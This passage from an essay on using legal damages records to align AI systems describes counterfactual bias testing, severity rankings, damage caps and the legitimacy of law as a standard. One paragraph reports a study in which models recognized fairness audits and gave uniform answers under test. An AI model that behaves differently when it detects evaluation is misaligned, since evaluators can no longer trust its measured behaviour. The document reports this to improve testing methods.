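These sources are most useful in combination. In the example with bounds, 80% of injured people had made no claim, and the average could be anywhere from $16,000 to $176,000. Suppose a register lets researchers draw a random sample of those people, 80% of the sample answer a survey, and their injuries average $30,000. Data would then be missing only for the 16% of all injured people who neither claimed nor would have answered. If the survey and the claims measure harm on the same scale, the average for all injured people must now lie between $35,200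 and $67,200, apart from sampling error.

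## Testing a model and deciding what to use it for

Every correction in the previous section depends on an assumption that the records usually can't confirm, so a developer who has corrected the data still has to test the finished model. The test is to change the victim's wealth, bargaining power or legal position while keeping the injury the same. How to interpret the result depends on what the model will be used for. An insurer's forecast should rise with the claimant's wage, because payments do, but the supermarket's cleaning system should not protect well-paid shoppers more carefully than others.

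### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired test, the model receives two copies of a file that differ in one fact. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies this method to descriptions of emergency patients, adding a single phrase such as a statement that the patient has no insurance. The symptoms, vital signs and examination findings stay the same, so a change in the model's prediction must come from the phrase or from random variation in its answers.

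Suppose a developer has 200 files on claimants with broken wrists. None of them missed work, so a higher wage would not increase their financial loss. The developer asks the model to value each injury in dollars, then changes one fact in all 200 files and asks again.

| Change to the file | Average change in the value |
|---|---|
| None, same file run again | $300 |
| Birthday in May instead of March | −$200 |
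| Wage of $160,000 instead of $40,000 | $9,000 |
| A well-known law firm instead of no lawyer | $14,000 |
| Two more operations on the wrist | $36,000 |

If the changes for the higher wage have a standard deviation of $30,000, the standard error of their average is $30,000 ÷ √200, or about $2,100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about $4,800 to $13,200, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Quadrupling the wage changes the model's output a quarter as much as adding two operations, which is a serious fault in a model that is supposed to value the injury. An insurer, however, would want to keep both the wage effect and the lawyer effect if real payments differ by similar amounts.

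With only 20 files, the interval would run from about −$4,100 to $22,100, and the developer might wrongly report that wealth made no difference. Young and Matthews (2026) faced this limit in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, where they gave language models the same pain cases with the patient's race and sex changed. Every difference in rated pain was smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. But for strong painkillers, their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so they reported "no detected difference, not proof of none".

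The choice of model mattered far more in these tests than the patient's identity. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A developer who changes the model therefore has to repeat the test.

The other rows in the table are controls. Running the same file again measures random variation. The extra operations show whether the model responds to the injury at all, which matters because a model that ignored the file would pass every test for bias. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used both kinds of control on three AI systems that decided what customers should receive after complaining about a financial company. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. On 1,000 new complaints, the average gaps between groups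 in how often customers received money were all below half a percentage point.

Two versions of the same customer complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Such reversals hardly affect the average when they go in both directions, so a developer should report how many claimants would get a different result as well as the average.

Priest's controls also suggest that fault affected these systems' decisions much more than the size of the loss did. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when the complaint described a documented bank error that had cost the customer money than when it described the customer's own mistake or terms she had agreed to. Multiplying every dollar amount by ten raised the share of complaints awarded money by only 6 to 12 points in the two GPT models. Giving fault this much weight is reasonable when deciding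 whether a company owes anything, but a model that valued injuries this way would be measuring blame rather than how bad the injury was.

Race is harder to change in a test file than a wage, because a model may become careful when the file states the claimant's race outright, and a name can also suggest her class or age. Young and Matthews therefore tried both explicit labels and names, with two names for each group in their own cases. Changing the writing style can also change the facts. Two AI auditors judged that 3.3% and 11.7% of Priest's rewrites had changed a fact that could affect the remedy, although he gave instructions to preserve every fact.

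Models can also recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. When asked to rank four nearly identical applications side by side, the models tied them every time, even when the only difference was a hobby. When later asked the purpose of such requests, the models usually identified them as fairness tests. These ties are weak evidence of how a model treats applicants who really differ, so Vohra and Ravikiran also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. To test their method, they added artificial differences to the triage rankings. The method recovered a large difference well but could not reliably detect the smallest.

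If changing a claimant's race changes the model's estimate, the developer should ask the model to estimate lost earnings and pain separately. If the gap is in lost earnings, and appears only when the file comes from a state that still allows race-based projections, it probably reflects the earnings tables. A gap in the value of pain would need another explanation.

Paired tests that change only a person's wealth miss the effect of wealth on how the model rates the injury itself. In the earlier example, the model ranked the quarry workers' disease far below the dentists' equally bad one, though its data included no wages. Adding a wage to the file might not change that ranking, so the model could pass the test for wealth and still be badly wrong about how the two diseases compare.

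### Comparing the ranking with severity ratings

To find that kind of error, the developer needs judgments of severity from people who have not seen the payments. Suppose doctors and former patients rank five injuries from worst to mildest: paralysed legs, a back injury common among warehouse workers, a hand injury common among surgeons, a broken hip and a broken wrist. The model's dollar values put the back injury fourth and otherwise keep the same order. Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings match completely, is

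ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7,

where d is the difference between an injury's two ranks and n is the number of injuries.

The correlation is fairly high, at 0.7, but all of the disagreement comes from moving one injury in the ranking, and that injury mostly affects low-paid workers. The developer should check whether the injuries the model ranks too low generally happen to poorer people. She should also compare the doctors' ratings with the former patients', since the two groups may disagree.

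Accurate forecasts of payments cannot replace this test. In an example from *Optimizing Numerical Estimation and Operational Efficiency in the Legal Domain* (2024), GPT-4 estimated compensation for lost fingers in five cases. It was exactly right in three and wrong by 10,000 New Taiwan dollars (NT$) in the other two, an average error of about 2%. But it estimated NT$260,000 for a thumb and two fingers and NT$250,000 for those three digits plus another finger, while the court awarded NT$250,000 and NT$260,000 respectively. That error is trivial for a claims department, but a system that used the estimates to compare injuries would rank losing four digits as less serious than losing three.

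Pu and colleagues report that the best model on the Strasbourg benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the court, but a model can raise this figure by copying the court's odd ranking of violations.

### Harms without claims and payments under a cap

A developer should also test the model on harms that rarely reach the records. The Swedish hip infections are a good test because reviewers found them in hospital notes whether or not the patient had filed a claim. The developer could describe the same infection in a 60-year-old after planned surgery, who might well claim, and in an 84-year-old after urgent surgery, who almost certainly wouldn't. If the model puts a much lower value on the older patient's infection, missing claims may be the reason. The older patient may also have fewer years left to live with the infection, so the developer should ask about one year of it in both cases.

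An equal value for both patients would be only mildly reassuring, because a model with few examples of older patients may give them the average for all patients. That average happens to be right here but could be badly wrong for an injury that is worse in old age.

Damage caps allow a test across time. Suppose a state limits damages for pain to $250,000 from January 1. The developer describes the same spinal injury in two files, one with a claim filed in December and one with a claim filed in February, and asks only about pain. The model's value falls from $700,000 to $280,000. For the same dates in a neighbouring state without a cap, it rises from $690,000 to $700,000. The estimated effect of the cap is

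($280,000 − $700,000) − ($700,000 − $690,000) = −$430,000.

If a model predicts smaller awards for paralysis after a vote in the legislature, it has learned something about what defendants must pay. That is useful to an insurer. But a system that used these predictions to weigh harms would treat paralysis as less serious after the vote, even though the injury is just as painful.

Even if the value had not fallen, the developer could not conclude that the model measures harm. The model might not have used the date, or its training data might have ended before the cap took effect. The developer can also check a milder injury. The shopper's $60,000 for pain is below the cap, so it should not change. If it also falls, the model may be applying the cap to every injury in the state, or lawyers there may have changed which cases they turn down.

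### Which uses the evidence supports

Outcome records are best suited to forecasting payments, because the payment is what the model is meant to predict. The model should pass a test on later cases, including some from after a change in the law, and it can use information about wages and lawyers. The main danger is that people will use the forecast for something else. Pu and her co-authors write that nobody should use their models to advise applicants or inform court decisions, partly because an award also recognizes whose suffering counts. A model trained on past awards could repeat past failures to recognize suffering.

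A developer who wants to teach a model which conduct is forbidden needs statutes and decisions about liability, but not the amounts of damages. The model can still treat people differently under the same rule. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for government benefits, although gender had no bearing on eligibility. Paired tests are easier to interpret for rules than for damages, because a rule often makes clear which facts should change the answer.

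A model could also learn from the reasons in judicial opinions, as later judges do in Caputo's account. A developer can test whether it has done so by changing the fact on which the reasoning depends. If the spill had been on the floor for 40 minutes instead of two, the model should be more likely to find the supermarket liable, and its explanation should mention the time. Changing only the shopper's name should not affect the result or the explanation. The explanation alone is not enough, because Kolt and colleagues warn that current methods for finding the reasons behind an AI system's output are often unreliable.

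Outcome records offer weaker support for ranking harms. They are most useful when one court, applying the same law, awarded separate amounts for pain to people with different injuries, and when independent severity ratings produce a similar order. If the records and the ratings disagree, the developer should normally trust the ratings, since the raters were at least asked how severe the injuries were. Even when the orders agree, she should not take the ratio between two awards as a measure of how much worse one injury is than the other.

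The most demanding use is setting how an AI system weighs harm to one person against harm to another. The earnings tables described earlier put a white boy's lost lifetime earnings at almost twice a Black girl's. A system that used these sums as weights would value preventing a disabling injury to one white boy almost as much as preventing the same injury to two Black girls. That would be unacceptable however accurately the system forecast awards.

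Leaving the weights unstated does not make them equal, because a general language model may already have some. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured them by asking models to choose between outcomes such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries. It fitted a curve to each model's choices, which one can write as

U(N) = a + b ln(N),

where N is the number of lives and a and b differ between countries. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that gives the same U as one life in another. If b is 1 for both countries and a is 0.69 higher for the first, one life there counts as much as two in the second, because ln(2) is about 0.69. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

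American damages would be very unlikely to produce that order, so the result is evidence that unplanned weights can come from other sources. A developer should measure these weights and replace them with ones chosen openly. Regulators already choose weights openly when they use the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor people. Payment records aren't enough to make this choice, because they don't show whose losses ought to count equally.

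### Does the defence of flawed law cover payments?

Critics of learning from law argue that it would carry existing inequality into AI systems. As Boeglin summarizes their case, law is unrepresentative even in democracies and reinforces an unequal distribution of power and capital. He replies that if this is true, the remedy is to reform the law for everyone. He does not see why its flaws should lead AI systems to follow different rules from the ones people impose on themselves.

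He adds that developers have to use some standard, and that nearly every alternative to law has serious problems of workability and legitimacy. His example is a system that follows effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Most voters have never endorsed its principles. He concludes that law "might be the best we've got".

Nay grants that law partly reflects political power, and expects that public efforts to improve the law would matter even more if powerful AI systems learned from it.

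Kolt and his co-authors worry that AI systems might magnify the law's biases as well as copy them, since a model can repeat the same bias in millions of cases, while a prejudiced official can decide only so many in a day. They think an aligned system clearly should refuse to follow laws that support genocide or slavery, but they find it harder to say what it should do about a lawful tax that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it. Because a system that chose which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law, they raise the possibility of aligning systems with international human rights. These problems are also why they treat legal compliance as a lower bound, meaning that a system may have to do more than the law requires.

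The replies are fairly persuasive for rules, because a legislature can repeal a bad rule and a system that follows current law will then stop following it. They are less persuasive for settlements, which nobody can repeal. If a state bans race-based earnings tables, the awards from earlier years remain in the training data, and later settlements still depend on who could afford to wait. Reforming the law for everyone would require changing people's savings, insurance and access to lawyers as well as the law of damages.

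Boeglin's appeal to the rules people impose on themselves also counts against using damages payments as weights. A driver generally owes the same care to a poor pedestrian as to a rich one, even though injuring the rich one may cost him more in damages. A vehicle that drove more carefully around high earners would be following the size of the payments rather than the duty that binds human drivers.

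The argument from legitimacy is stronger for some payments than for others. New York's legislators chose how many weeks of benefits to pay for a lost hand, and voters can object to that number. Jurors are members of the public performing a public duty, but a jury decides one case and has no authority to set a general price. The argument is weakest for private settlements.

Kolt and colleagues' lower bound is also hard to apply to dollar amounts. If a developer valued every harm at no less than its average payment, the quarry workers' disease would have a minimum of $178,500 and the dentists' equally bad disease a minimum of $406,500. To treat them equally, she would have to raise the first minimum, but she could not learn this from the payments. Some minimums would also be too high, since defendants sometimes pay large sums to avoid publicity over weak claims.

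### Surveys, paid raters and public deliberation

Boeglin claims that law may be the best available source, but surveys are an alternative. They can include people who never made a claim, though they leave out people who are too ill to answer or whom researchers cannot reach, and respondents may be unfair to others. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compares language models' answers with an international survey of values. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never justified", while most of the people surveyed chose something between "always" and "never". A developer who copied the majority's answer would have represented its opinion accurately but failed women whose husbands beat them.

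WEIRD in that title stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. In the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 gave answers closer to those of people in such countries than any other model did. That may be an advantage on this question, but it means a developer cannot use a model's opinions in place of a worldwide survey.

Developers already pay people to rate AI systems' answers, and could pay them to compare injuries. This is quicker than a national survey, but it reaches only people who take such work, and few of them are likely to be 84-year-olds recovering from a broken hip. Developers also write the instructions, so raters may agree because they followed the same guide.

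Training a model on human ratings does not guarantee that it will share even the raters' values. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Pickering, 2025) compared six language models with 100 crowdworkers. On 21 of 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people in the values their answers implied. The models also differed from each other on 27 tasks. The tasks were low-stakes and the group of people was small, so the study cannot show how the models would compare serious injuries. But it gives developers a reason to check a model against its raters before letting it replace them.

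Replacing raters with several models would probably not restore the missing variety. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) mapped the values of people and models together and found that the models clustered tightly near the edge, with narrower and more uniform values than any human population in the comparison. Agreement among ten models about an injury may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different lives.

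In public deliberation, a group of people hears evidence, discusses a question and tries to agree on a recommendation. This is better than a survey for choosing weights, because participants have to explain to each other why one person's injury should count for more than another's. Kolt and colleagues mention a few projects that gathered principles for AI systems this way, but they find that most alignment methods allow little meaningful public participation. A single parent with two jobs may not have time to take part, and a small panel can easily include nobody with the injury under discussion. Organizers can pay participants, provide childcare and reserve places for people with serious injuries.

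Nay objects that none of these sources has an authoritative way to combine the views of people who disagree. Organizers could partly answer this objection by sending the panel's recommendation to a legislature or a public agency. For example, a panel might recommend that a year with a given injury count equally whatever the victim earns, while a survey of patients and the public estimates how bad that year is. The agency would then have to publish and defend the weights, and people who thought their injuries counted for too little could challenge them.
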